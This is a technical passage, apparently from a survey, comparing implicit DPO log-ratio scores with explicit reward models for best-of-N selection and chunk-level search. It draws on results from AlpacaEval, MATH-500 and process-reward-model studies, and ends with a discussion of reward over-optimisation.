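Suppose W and K are both 2. The first round produces four beginnings with scores of 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, and the search keeps those with 1.2 and 0.9. In the next round, it extends the 1.2 beginning into texts with scores of 1.0 and 1.9, and the 0.9 beginning into texts with scores of 2.3 and 0.4. It keeps the texts with 2.3 and 1.9. The top-scoring text came from the 0.9 beginning, which a search with W = 1 would have dropped.

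When W = 1, K = N and the chunk length L is unlimited, every continuation is a complete answer, so the search is the same as best-of-N. The two methods generate about the same amount of text when N = WK. For example, to produce a 300-token answer with W = K = 2 and L = 30, the search draws four chunks in each of ten rounds. This comes to 1,200 tokens, the same as four complete answers.

Chunk-level search needs scores for unfinished text, so the explicit score has to come from a value model. A value model that predicts well from the first 30 tokens could perform better in this search without being any better at ranking finished answers, which is all that best-of-N requires. Results from the search are therefore indirect evidence about best-of-N.

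With implicit scores and equal sample budgets, search beat best-of-16 on both tasks, and by a wide margin on summaries. For reviews, Zhou and colleagues got the highest gold reward with short chunks, keeping one beginning and drawing 16 continuations. For summaries, chunks of intermediate length worked best, with eight beginnings kept and two continuations drawn from each. They suggest that sentiment depends on small word choices, so a partial review's score already predicts its final score well, whereas a summary that scores best halfway through may end up scoring poorly.

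Liu and colleagues then tried each score in the search. The explicit score raised the gold reward substantially on both tasks, and the implicit score raised it less. When they instead used the scores to adjust the base model's probabilities for each next token, the order reversed on film reviews, where the implicit score helped noticeably and the explicit score had little effect. Integrated value guidance therefore uses the implicit score to adjust each token's probability and the explicit score to rank chunks. It reached the highest gold reward on both tasks.

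The experiments also included best-of-16 sampling with each score, but the conclusions are based on search and token-level adjustment. If the explicit score's advantage grows with the length of the text being ranked, the explicit score should be the better choice for whole answers, but this is an extrapolation from two lengths, single tokens and five-token chunks.

### Implicit scores on AlpacaEval 2.0

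AlpacaEval 2.0 is a harder test, with 805 prompts from various public datasets. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, compares each answer with its own answer to the same prompt. The results below are length-controlled win rates in per cent.

For this test, Zhou and colleagues used two published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models as scorers instead of training their own. The Zephyr pair is Zephyr 7B Beta and the same model before DPO, and the Tulu pair is Tulu 2 before and after DPO. In the table, "Search" means chunk-level beam search with WK = N.

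| Base model | N | No selection | Zephyr pair, best-of-N | Zephyr pair, search | Tulu pair, best-of-N | Tulu pair, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 16 | 10.08 | 13.11 | **13.65** | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4 | 16.18 | 17.57 | **19.10** | 16.73 | 19.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.92 | 25.35 | **27.17** | 22.42 | 25.96 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.42 | 36.60 | 37.92 | 35.96 | **39.09** |
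| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 4 | 16.00 | 19.59 | **20.07** | 18.60 | 19.80 |

Best-of-N improved on the base model in nine of the ten cases. The average gain was 2.5 points with the Zephyr pair and 1.1 with the Tulu pair. Search did better than best-of-N every time, by 1.7 points on average.

The scorers were weaker than most of the models they helped. Zephyr's own win rate was 13.20%, yet using its log-ratio to choose among Llama-3-70B-Instruct's answers raised the larger model's win rate from 34.42% to 36.60%. This result is above both models' own win rates, although Zhou and colleagues describe best-of-N as mainly interpolating between the weak model and the strong one. It fits better with the finding of Razin and colleagues that an implicit scorer can evaluate answers it could not have generated.

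DPO raised the Zephyr model's length-controlled win rate from 7.54% to 13.20%, but the Tulu model's only from 9.03% to 9.46%. Without the correction for length, the Tulu model improved from 5.38% to 8.10%. Its training therefore probably changed the length of its answers, and a log-ratio rewards whatever training changed. This could explain why the Tulu pair was the weaker scorer, though two pairs are too few to establish it.

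The one decline, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Tulu pair, is too small to mean much. If each comparison were either won or lost, a win rate of 22% over 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Using the same prompts before and after selection makes the estimated difference more precise, but the tables don't include its standard error. The direction of the change also depends on the judge, since two reward models rated the selected answers higher than the unselected ones. The average UltraRM score rose from 2.68 to 3.04.

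The same paper also reports a rough control, a beam search that used no outside score and looked for answers to which the base model assigned high probability. This changed the win rates of the four Llama models by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. Most of the gains with the Zephyr pair are well outside that range, so they probably come from the score and not just from the extra computation.

These results cannot show how the gain depends on N, because the papers do not vary N for any one model on this benchmark. The smaller open models got 16 candidates, while the 70-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 got four, so comparing N = 16 with N = 4 also means comparing different base models.

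The search used chunks of 100 tokens instead of 30 for GPT-3.5, because the model was available only through an API and every new request had to send and process the whole text so far. Search beat best-of-4 by only 0.5 and 1.2 points with GPT-3.5, compared with 1.3 to 3.1 points with the 70-billion-parameter models. The smaller gain would be expected if longer chunks make the search more like best-of-N, but the different base model could also explain it.

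### Explicit scores on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues used the same benchmark and judge with two sets of scorers. In the "Tulu" set-up, the implicit score comes from the Tulu pair again, and the explicit score comes from a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained further on UltraFeedback. In the "Ultra" set-up, both scores come from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The search uses W = 2, K = 2 and L = 30, so its sample budget equals that of best-of-4.

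| Set-up and base model | No selection | Explicit best-of-4 | Implicit search | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.04 | 12.00 | 11.96 | **13.76** |
| Tulu, Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.93 | 18.70 | 18.57 | **19.32** |
| Tulu, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.51 | 22.10 | 22.77 | **27.50** |
| Tulu, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.58 | 28.71 | 28.62 | **32.49** |
| Ultra, Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.04 | 12.51 | 12.36 | **13.31** |
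| Ultra, Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.93 | 18.58 | 18.20 | **19.82** |
| Ultra, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.51 | 24.04 | 22.78 | **26.78** |
| Ultra, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.58 | 29.29 | 28.76 | **31.57** |

Best-of-4 sampling with the explicit reward score improved every base model, by an average of 2.4 points in the Tulu set-up and 3.1 in the Ultra set-up. Within the search, the explicit score beat the implicit one in all eight rows, by an average of 2.8 points in the Tulu set-up and 2.3 in the Ultra set-up.

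The Ultra rows are the better evidence because the two scorers share a starting model and a training dataset. The lead ranges from 1.0 point on Llama-2-7b-chat to 4.0 on Mistral (26.78 against 22.78). Each of the two Llama gaps is small enough to be noise on its own. The same scorer leads in all four tests, which is stronger evidence, although the tests are not independent because they share prompts and scorers.

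UltraRM also rated the search that used the explicit score higher for all four base models in the Ultra set-up. Starling, another reward model, did so for three and rated the two searches almost equally on Llama-2-70b-chat. Their ratings are weaker evidence than GPT-4-turbo's, because both models are explicit scorers and may make the same errors as the score they are judging.

The two scores gave very different results when applied to single tokens. Adjusting Mistral's token probabilities with the explicit score in the Tulu set-up lowered its average UltraRM rating from 2.05 to −8.01, while the implicit score raised it slightly, to 2.27. The explicit score's failure here is not evidence about how well it ranks whole answers, but it does show that which score is better depends on what it is used for.

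The combined method, integrated value guidance, did best on both Llama 2 models in both set-ups. In the Tulu set-up it brought Llama-2-7b-chat to 16.46%, compared with 13.76% for explicit search alone. On Mistral and Mixtral it beat explicit search in only one of four cases (33.75% against 32.49%). It is also slow, because the tuned and reference models must process every token as the base model writes it. Liu and colleagues conclude that chunk-level search alone may be more efficient in practice.

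### Is the explicit score better for best-of-N?

The table has no column for implicit best-of-4, which would be the most useful one to see. Liu and colleagues state that they left it out because it performed weakly, and their appendix tables omit it too. That is evidence for the explicit score, but the reader cannot tell whether implicit selection was half a point or three points behind.

The earlier paper fills the gap for one model, Llama-2-70b-chat. It appears in both papers with the same Tulu pair, benchmark and N = 4. Implicit best-of-4 raised the model's win rate by 0.6 points, from 16.18% to 16.73%, and explicit best-of-4 raised it by 1.8 points, from 16.93% to 18.70%.

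The explicit scorer was built on Llama 3, a newer and stronger model than the Llama 2 behind the Tulu pair, so the difference may come from the models rather than the type of score. The starting points also differ by 0.75 points, even though both are plain samples from the same model. Implicit search with the same pair and settings on that model gave 19.04% in one paper and 18.57% in the other. The 1.2-point difference between the two gains is not much larger than these discrepancies.

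The later paper is also inconsistent about N for explicit best-of-N. The caption of its main AlpacaEval figure gives N = 16, while its appendix, its tables and another caption give N = 4. Four is more likely because, according to the appendix, N was chosen to match the search budget. If N was 16, a gain of 1.8 points would correspond to roughly 1.0 at N = 4 under the normal model, which is still slightly above the implicit score's 0.6.

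Llama-2-7b-chat provides a second, looser comparison. Implicit best-of-16 with the Tulu pair gained 1.5 points, while the explicit score in the Tulu set-up gained 2.0. The explicit score did better whether it had 16 candidates or only 4. But the Zephyr pair gained 3.0 points on the same model with 16 candidates, more than either explicit scorer. The choice of tuned model can evidently matter as much as the choice between implicit and explicit scores.

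In the Ultra set-up, explicit best-of-4 beat implicit *search* on all four base models, by 0.6 points on average. Implicit search had beaten implicit best-of-N in all ten earlier cases, by 1.7 points on average. If search helps the Ultra pair about as much as it helped the Zephyr and Tulu pairs, explicit best-of-4 leads implicit best-of-4 by about 2 points. This is the main reason to think that the explicit score's lead carries over to best-of-N, since it does not rely on the stronger Llama 3 scorer.

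The stronger explicit scorer did not clearly help, which makes the mismatch in the Tulu set-up look less serious. Explicit best-of-4 had a higher win rate with the Llama 3 scorer than with the Llama 2 scorer on only one of the four base models, but UltraRM rated the Llama 3 scorer's choices higher on all four. Since the better explicit scorer depends on whether GPT-4-turbo or UltraRM is the judge, a gap of a point or two between scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

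Liu and colleagues tested only one way of training each score, DPO for the implicit and FUDGE for the explicit, and had no theory to explain their results. The later finding that log-ratios depend on particular words is one possible explanation for their AlpacaEval results, since the base models phrase things differently from the training answers. The papers don't test this explanation.

### Newer base models

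Later work has mostly tested one type of score at a time. In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) used implicit scores from a much smaller pair of models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 before and after instruction tuning. They used these scores to rank answers to prompts from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset, and evaluated the results with two reward models, UltraRM and one trained for that dataset. Higher reward-model scores are better, but the two models' scales are not comparable.

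| Base model | OpenAssistant judge, no selection | OpenAssistant judge, best-of-N | UltraRM, no selection | UltraRM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | **0.91** | −3.05 | **−1.13** |
| Llama-3-8B | **−0.68** | −1.28 | **−9.15** | −10.40 |
| Llama-2-7b | **−0.75** | −1.22 | **−9.56** | −10.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | **1.49** | **0.62** | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | **0.90** | −3.45 | **−2.19** |
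| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.79 | **0.95** | −3.89 | **−3.52** |
| Tulu-2-7b | −0.13 | **0.46** | −6.48 | **−5.59** |
| Tulu-2-dpo-7b | 0.52 | **0.57** | −4.80 | **−4.24** |

Selection helped in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Both judges rated answers from Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7b as worse with selection. These two models have had no instruction tuning, and neither has the reference model in the scoring pair, so their candidates may resemble the reference model's text. If so, longer answers tend to get lower log-ratios, and selection may favour answers that stop too soon. This is at best part of the explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B has had no instruction tuning either and its answers did not get worse.

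The failures need to be read with care because the printed formula for the score divides the tuned model's log-probability by the reference model's instead of subtracting one from the other. Both numbers are negative, so the quotient is largest for answers that training made less likely relative to their starting probability. Of the three invented candidates in the section on computing the scores, the quotient would select B, which has the lowest log-ratio. The algorithm in the appendix subtracts, so the formula is probably a misprint. If the experiments did use the quotient, the best-of-N column would not show how well the implicit score selects answers.

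Ding and colleagues also repeated the summary task with GPT-2 scorers and more recent base models. For Llama-2-7b-chat, their method, a tree search guided by log-ratios, reached a gold reward of 2.78. The base model without guidance came second at 2.14, so best-of-N with the implicit score was no better than taking a single answer. A scorer with 124 million parameters may improve results little when the base model can already write decent summaries.

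On the style benchmark by Zhou and Li, the explicit Tulu 3 scorer led in every domain at picking the best of four answers, by about 10 points in chat and safety, 7 in writing and 5 in reasoning. These leads are larger than those on AlpacaEval, but the style benchmark measures the share of right choices, while AlpacaEval measures the share of wins against GPT-4-turbo. The style benchmark's candidates are also more varied than four samples from one model.

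Explicit scorers differ a good deal from one another. *PaTaRM* (2025) compared two kinds of trained reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, by having each select the best of eight answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The new kind adapts its scoring to the task, and it improved the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.33% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the 2024 papers, which used an older opponent and judge. Because the choice of explicit scorer can make a noticeable difference, an experiment with only one implicit and one explicit scorer cannot show whether a gap between them comes from the type of scorer or the particular models.

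Later work also uses explicit scores to search over partial answers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) ranks blocks of text with a reward model, much as chunk-level beam search does, but varies how many partial answers it keeps from block to block.

However, an explicit score does not guarantee a useful selection. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) used the explicit Tulu 3 reward model to score answers from a version of Tulu 3 that had not yet had preference training. It tested five datasets that measure error rates instead of a judge's preferences. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, reduced errors on all five as the number of samples grew, although its gains levelled off early. Best-of-N did not improve as reliably, and the paper concludes that it is not an effective method for such general tasks.

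## Best-of-N comparisons on mathematics

On mathematics, the implicit score has sometimes beaten the explicit one. Yuan and colleagues' best log-ratio scorer from 2024 selected correct solutions more often, on average, than any of the eight explicit scorers they compared it with, but only two of the eight were trained on the same data as the log-ratio scorer. In a 2025 comparison that used different candidate solutions, two published implicit scorers came last.

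### Training on right and wrong solutions

Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 mathematics problems and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained log-ratio scorers from the same model with four losses. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) used pairs of one right and one wrong solution. Ordinary cross-entropy and KTO, which is based on an economic theory of how people weigh gains and losses, used single solutions.

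The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each candidate received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each N column averages over the three base models, each base-model column averages over the three values of N, and the last column averages all nine results.

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | All |
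|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | – | – | – | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Implicit, DPO | 48.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | **50.4** |
| Implicit, NCA | 46.7 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 23.5 | 53.7 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 47.3 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 |
| Explicit outcome, EurusRM | 45.3 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 70.3 | 46.9 |
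| Explicit outcome, Skywork | 45.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 19.7 | 49.2 | 71.7 | 46.8 |
| Explicit outcome, ArmoRM | 45.0 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 48.6 | 70.8 | 46.6 |
| Explicit process, RLHFlow (Mistral data) | 47.3 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 24.9 | 51.5 | 71.0 | 49.1 |
| Explicit process, RLHFlow (DeepSeek data) | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 21.8 | 54.8 | 70.7 | 49.1 |
| Explicit process, Math-Shepherd (retrained) | 45.4 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 22.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 47.8 |

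The two remaining explicit scorers averaged 45.7 (AutoPSV, also retrained) and 45.6 (the official Math-Shepherd release).

The KTO scorer's average is below those of six of the eight explicit scorers, and the cross-entropy scorer's is below those of both RLHFlow models, so the table does not support Yuan and colleagues' claim that all four of their variants outperform the baselines. The DPO scorer leads those two models by 1.3 points. With 500 problems, a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Averaging nine results reduces this error, but only partly, because the results share the same problems.

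The DPO scorer beats the retrained Math-Shepherd model by 2.6 points. This is the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same problems and solutions. The table's three explicit outcome scorers are all published models trained on other problems and solutions, so their lower averages may reflect their training data.

### Weak and strong base models

For Mistral, the weakest base model, selection with the DPO scorer added 9.0 points at N = 4, 14.8 at N = 16 and 19.2 at N = 64. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gains were 9.4, 10.8 and 12.4 points. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they were 8.6, 8.0 and 9.0, so nearly all the benefit came from the first four candidates.

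Stronger models have fewer errors to remove, so the gains at N = 64 are much closer together when measured as a share of the errors made with a single sample. Selection removed 21% of Mistral's errors, 22% of the smaller Llama's and 24% of the larger Llama's. At N = 4, the shares were 10%, 17% and 23%. Mistral needs more candidates because its correct solutions are rarer, as the coverage formula would suggest.

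### The cost of step labels

Math-Shepherd's step labels come from sampled continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this approach needs 38.8 times as much computation as their cross-entropy scorer, counting both data collection and training. (Their abstract describes the saving as one of training data, but the calculation concerns computation.)

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In the earlier example, labelling a ten-step solution took 80 continuations. If the steps are equally long, the continuations average 45% of a full solution, so together they contain as much text as 36 solutions. Including the original solution, the total is 37 times the text needed for a single right-or-wrong label.

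The ratio was higher for DPO, between about 40 and 147 depending on the amount of data. DPO cannot use a problem if the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, so it trained on less data. With only two solutions per problem, it had too few pairs to learn well, while cross-entropy still produced a useful scorer from one solution per problem.

This saving comes from avoiding step labels, so it isn't specific to the log-ratio. An explicit outcome scorer can learn from the same right-or-wrong labels. But the log-ratio also gives a score for every step without further training, by the prefix identity explained earlier.

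Yuan and colleagues also tried a second round of training on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The average over the nine results fell from 50.4 to 50.1. They caution that the labels were noisy and the training method may not have been the best, so better step labels might still help.

### Without the reference model

Dropping the reference model only at selection time barely changed accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also trained a DPO scorer without the reference model and left it out of the selection score. The average was 50.3, almost the same as before. The effect varied by base model. At N = 64, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 25.6% for Mistral and rose from 72.2% to 74.0% for the largest Llama.

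Ranking candidates by the original Llama model's log-probabilities, without any reward training, averaged 45.8, within about a point of all three explicit outcome models. An ordinary language model's estimates of how likely each step was could therefore provide much of what those models contributed.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is why the reference model can be dropped. If the reference model already gives good steps a high probability, subtracting its log-probability lowers their scores and raises those of improbable bad steps. This argument would not apply to a reference model that was poor at mathematics.

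### Good scorers that solve badly

A log-ratio scorer is a language model, so it can attempt the problems itself. The original Llama solved 45.2% of MATH-500. This fell to 25.8% after DPO training, 28.6% after cross-entropy training and 35.6% after NCA training, but rose slightly to 46.6% after KTO training.

The models that ranked first and last as scorers thus swapped places as solvers. This agrees with the proof by Razin and colleagues that an implicit scorer can rank answers well without being able to write them. A model's own test results are therefore a poor guide when choosing a scorer.

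### Combining scores with votes

Problems with a single final answer also allow majority voting, which needs no scorer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Suppose three candidate solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a fourth gives 15, with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, and best-of-4 returns 15. Weighted voting, which sums the scores for each answer, also returns 15, by 0.9 to 0.7. But if every score were 0.5 higher, weighted voting would return 12, by 2.2 to 1.4. Adding a constant to every score can therefore change the result of weighted voting but not of best-of-N, and preference pairs don't determine that constant.

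In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the cross-entropy and KTO scorers did worse than majority voting when used alone to select answers. Both beat it when combined with votes, and cross-entropy then became the best of the four losses. One possible reason is that cross-entropy ties the score to the probability that the answer is correct, but these two scorers also had the most room to improve.

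### A DPO verifier and a conventional one on the same data

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared an implicit and an explicit outcome scorer trained on the same data. They sampled 48 solutions per problem from fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama models. They trained the implicit scorer with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and it ranked whole solutions by their log-probability, without subtracting the reference model's log-probability. The explicit scorer was a conventional verifier like that of Cobbe and colleagues, trained both to write solutions and to classify them as right or wrong.

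To measure best-of-k accuracy, they drew N = 128 candidates per problem and averaged over every possible subset of k. There is no need to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and number them from 1. Candidate $i$ ranks first in a subset if the other $k-1$ members all come from the $N-i$ candidates below it. Counting these subsets for every right candidate, and dividing by the number of all subsets, gives the accuracy

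$$A_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where $R$ is the set of positions that hold right solutions. With four candidates, of which only the second and third are right, there are six subsets of two. The first candidate leads three of them, the second two and the third one, so best-of-2 accuracy is 3/6, or 50%.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the conventional verifier could not make effective use of more than four candidates, while the DPO verifier kept improving until about 16. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the conventional verifier fell behind with more than 16 candidates.

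This is good evidence for the implicit score, but Hosseini and colleagues limit their claim to verifiers trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A new output layer may need more extensive changes to the model than a log-ratio does, so training all the weights might have narrowed the gap.

The DPO verifier became worse at solving problems itself after a few training updates, while its selections improved. It also beat majority voting, though by slightly less when k exceeded 64. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, the researchers saw no gain from weighted voting.

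### EurusPRM on stronger candidates

EurusPRM is a pair of published 7-billion-parameter scorers, Stage 1 and Stage 2, trained by the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes both in a best-of-8 comparison. The team drew the candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

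| Selection method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 (implicit) | 61.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 (implicit) | 62.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (explicit) | 64.2 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data (explicit) | 64.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (explicit) | 64.8 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data (explicit) | 64.9 |
| Qwen model with human step labels (explicit) | 64.9 |
| Majority voting | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (explicit) | **67.6** |
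| At least one of the eight is right | 74.7 |

The two EurusPRM models took the last two places on all seven benchmarks, behind the same Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow models that the DPO scorer had beaten in the earlier study. Majority voting beat every scorer of similar size except the Qwen team's own new model.

The rule for combining step scores may have hurt EurusPRM. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each process model's step scores together, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is right. An implicit step score is instead a change in expected reward, and Yuan and colleagues had used the lowest step score rather than the product. But multiplying also hurt some explicit scorers. When Zhang and colleagues compared rules, scorers trained on labels from sampled continuations did much better with the last step's score than with the product or the lowest score.

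They also point out that best-of-N gives credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, so a scorer that rejects such solutions can lose accuracy. EurusPRM-Stage2 found the error in 27% of such solutions, compared with 14% for Math-Shepherd. However, this doesn't excuse its result, because it also rejected many sound solutions. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, it accepted only 44% of fully correct solutions, while Math-Shepherd accepted 92%.

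### Explicit scorers without step labels

Later explicit scorers also learn to score steps from labels that only mark whole solutions as right or wrong. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a right solution as right and every step of a wrong one as wrong. Many of these labels are false, since a wrong solution can begin with several good steps. The model therefore divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option called the buffer, which can take some of the probability when a step is doubtful.

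FreePRM reached an average F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2. The two scorers had different training data, and the explicit output layer alone does not account for the gap. The training program randomly counts the buffer at some steps and ignores it at others, so that the model cannot simply choose the buffer every time. Using a fifth of the data, Sun and colleagues raised FreePRM's score from 28.5 to 49.1 by adding this randomness and extra weight on the final step.

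Unlike best-of-N, ProcessBench also requires a cut-off that works across problems, because a scorer has to decide whether each step is wrong. Log-ratios are not comparable across prompts. Results from Gao and colleagues show that ProcessBench F1 and best-of-N accuracy are only loosely related. With the smallest Qwen3 model, F1 was 11 points higher than with the DPO scorer, but best-of-N accuracy was only 3 points higher, at 28.1% compared with 25.1%. The gains over the cross-entropy scorer were 14 points in F1 and 2 points in best-of-N accuracy.

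In their own best-of-N test on MATH-500, Sun and colleagues compared FreePRM with majority voting, an outcome model and a process model trained on step labels. FreePRM beat the first two and roughly matched the third. With eight candidates, it was up to 11.2 points more accurate than majority voting. That test leaves open how it would compare with a log-ratio scorer. (The terms can mislead here: *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classes FreePRM as implicit because it needs no step labels, although its score comes from an output layer.)

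Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, criticise the log-ratio loss for adding up all the steps, which gives each the same share of the credit or blame. One wrong step is enough to spoil a solution. Their explicit scorer predicts, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred, and training combines these predictions as

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

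A small $\alpha$ gives most of the weight to the highest error probability. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while this formula gives 0.87 with $\alpha = 0.2$. Using the maximum itself failed in preliminary tests because the model learned to score only the complete solution, and its predictions at earlier points were meaningless. Jia and colleagues report that their scorer finds errors and selects best-of-N solutions better than other scorers trained on outcome labels, including log-ratio scorers.

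False step labels can make selection worse. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on pseudo-labels for steps did substantially worse than the other explicit methods on MATH-500. The best method averaged 74.4% over six base models and N from 8 to 128, slightly above the Qwen team's process model, which had much more step-level training data.

### Scoring the base model's hidden states

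The scorers so far use a second language model to evaluate the finished text. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the hidden states that the base model computes while generating the text. In a preliminary test, a linear classifier using the states of a single layer distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time.

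Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the hidden states from all layers at each token and computes two numbers from them with a linear layer: a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

This score is explicit, like a reward model's, but the scorer for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) has only about 270,000 parameters. Its training data consisted of 6,000 problems per dataset, each with eight solutions from the base model labeled right or wrong.

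On MATH, SWIFT averaged 57.5% over three base models and N = 4, 16 and 64, compared with 52.9% for the best conventional reward model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SWIFT raised accuracy from 47.2% with one sample to 62.6% with 64. The DPO scorer of Yuan and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy from 44.6% to 57.0%. The comparison is loose because the sampling temperatures differed, but SWIFT, an explicit scorer trained on the base model's own solutions, improved accuracy at least as much as the implicit DPO scorer.

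SWIFT needs access to the base model's internals. A version that uses only token scores works with some closed models, but neither version works for users who receive only text. Each base model also needs its own scorer.

### Why mathematics differs from chat

Right-or-wrong labels contain less noise than human preferences, which might help implicit scorers more than explicit ones, but none of these studies varied the noise for both. Even with clean labels, the implicit scorer that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics did barely better than guessing on mathematics pairs from another source.

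Scoring by steps is not necessary for the advantage either, since Hosseini and colleagues ranked whole solutions and still found the DPO verifier ahead. Scoring by steps may increase the advantage, but Yuan and colleagues used the lowest step score in all their main results, so those results cannot show how much that rule contributed.

A better-supported explanation is that the scorers were trained on solutions like the ones they ranked. Averaged over N, the DPO scorer trained on Llama solutions beat the RLHFlow model trained on Mistral solutions by 4.0 points on the smaller Llama's candidates, but lost to it by 1.0 point on Mistral's. This would also fit the token explanation for the implicit score's weakness on chat, because candidates that resemble the training solutions share some of their wording.

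Direct tests of this idea give mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues replaced half the training solutions with ones from the untuned Llama base model, the average fell by only 0.4 points, though the two models are closely related. Guo and colleagues further trained EurusRM, an explicit reward model, on solutions from the base models whose outputs it would rank. Its average rose from 84.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K but only from 51.0% to 51.1% on MATH.

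The choice of baselines probably explains part of the contrast too. Most of the explicit scorers that lost to the log-ratio were trained on different data. In the best-of-N test by Gao and colleagues, where implicit and explicit scorers were trained on the same data, the older implicit scores had no clear lead. The missing experiment is to fully train an explicit outcome scorer on the roughly 264,000 labelled solutions that Yuan and colleagues used and test it on the same candidates.

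## What a larger N does when the score has errors

The correlation model used earlier assumes that the score is equally informative about all candidates, so it cannot show a larger N doing harm. Real scores often have their largest errors on rare answers, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate, so a single badly overrated answer can be chosen over better ones. Beyond some N, the score of the chosen answer may keep rising while its true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

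### One flawed answer in 200

Suppose one in 200 answers from the base model is bad but outscores every ordinary answer. It could be a long solution that looks careful but reaches the wrong number. Assume its quality is 3 standard deviations below average, and that score and quality have a correlation of 0.6 among ordinary answers.

A pool of N candidates contains no flawed answer with probability $0.995^N$. In that case the gain is $0.6\,m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum from the correlation model. Otherwise best-of-N returns a flawed answer and loses 3. The expected gain is therefore

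$$0.995^N \times 0.6\, m_N \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.995^N)$$

| | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawed answer in the pool | 2% | 8% | 27% | 72% |
| Gain if there were no flawed answers | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| Actual expected gain | 0.55 | **0.75** | 0.20 | −1.70 |

The best N is 14, but any N from 10 to 20 does nearly as well. At about N = 80, the chosen answer is on average no better than a single random one.

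The flaw is hard to see in the usual benchmarks because only about 1% of random pairs contain a flawed answer. It lowers the score's pairwise accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.8%.

### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave this pattern its best-known description in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and measured the gold reward of the answers that the smaller models selected. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the results for best-of-N fitted the curve

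$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

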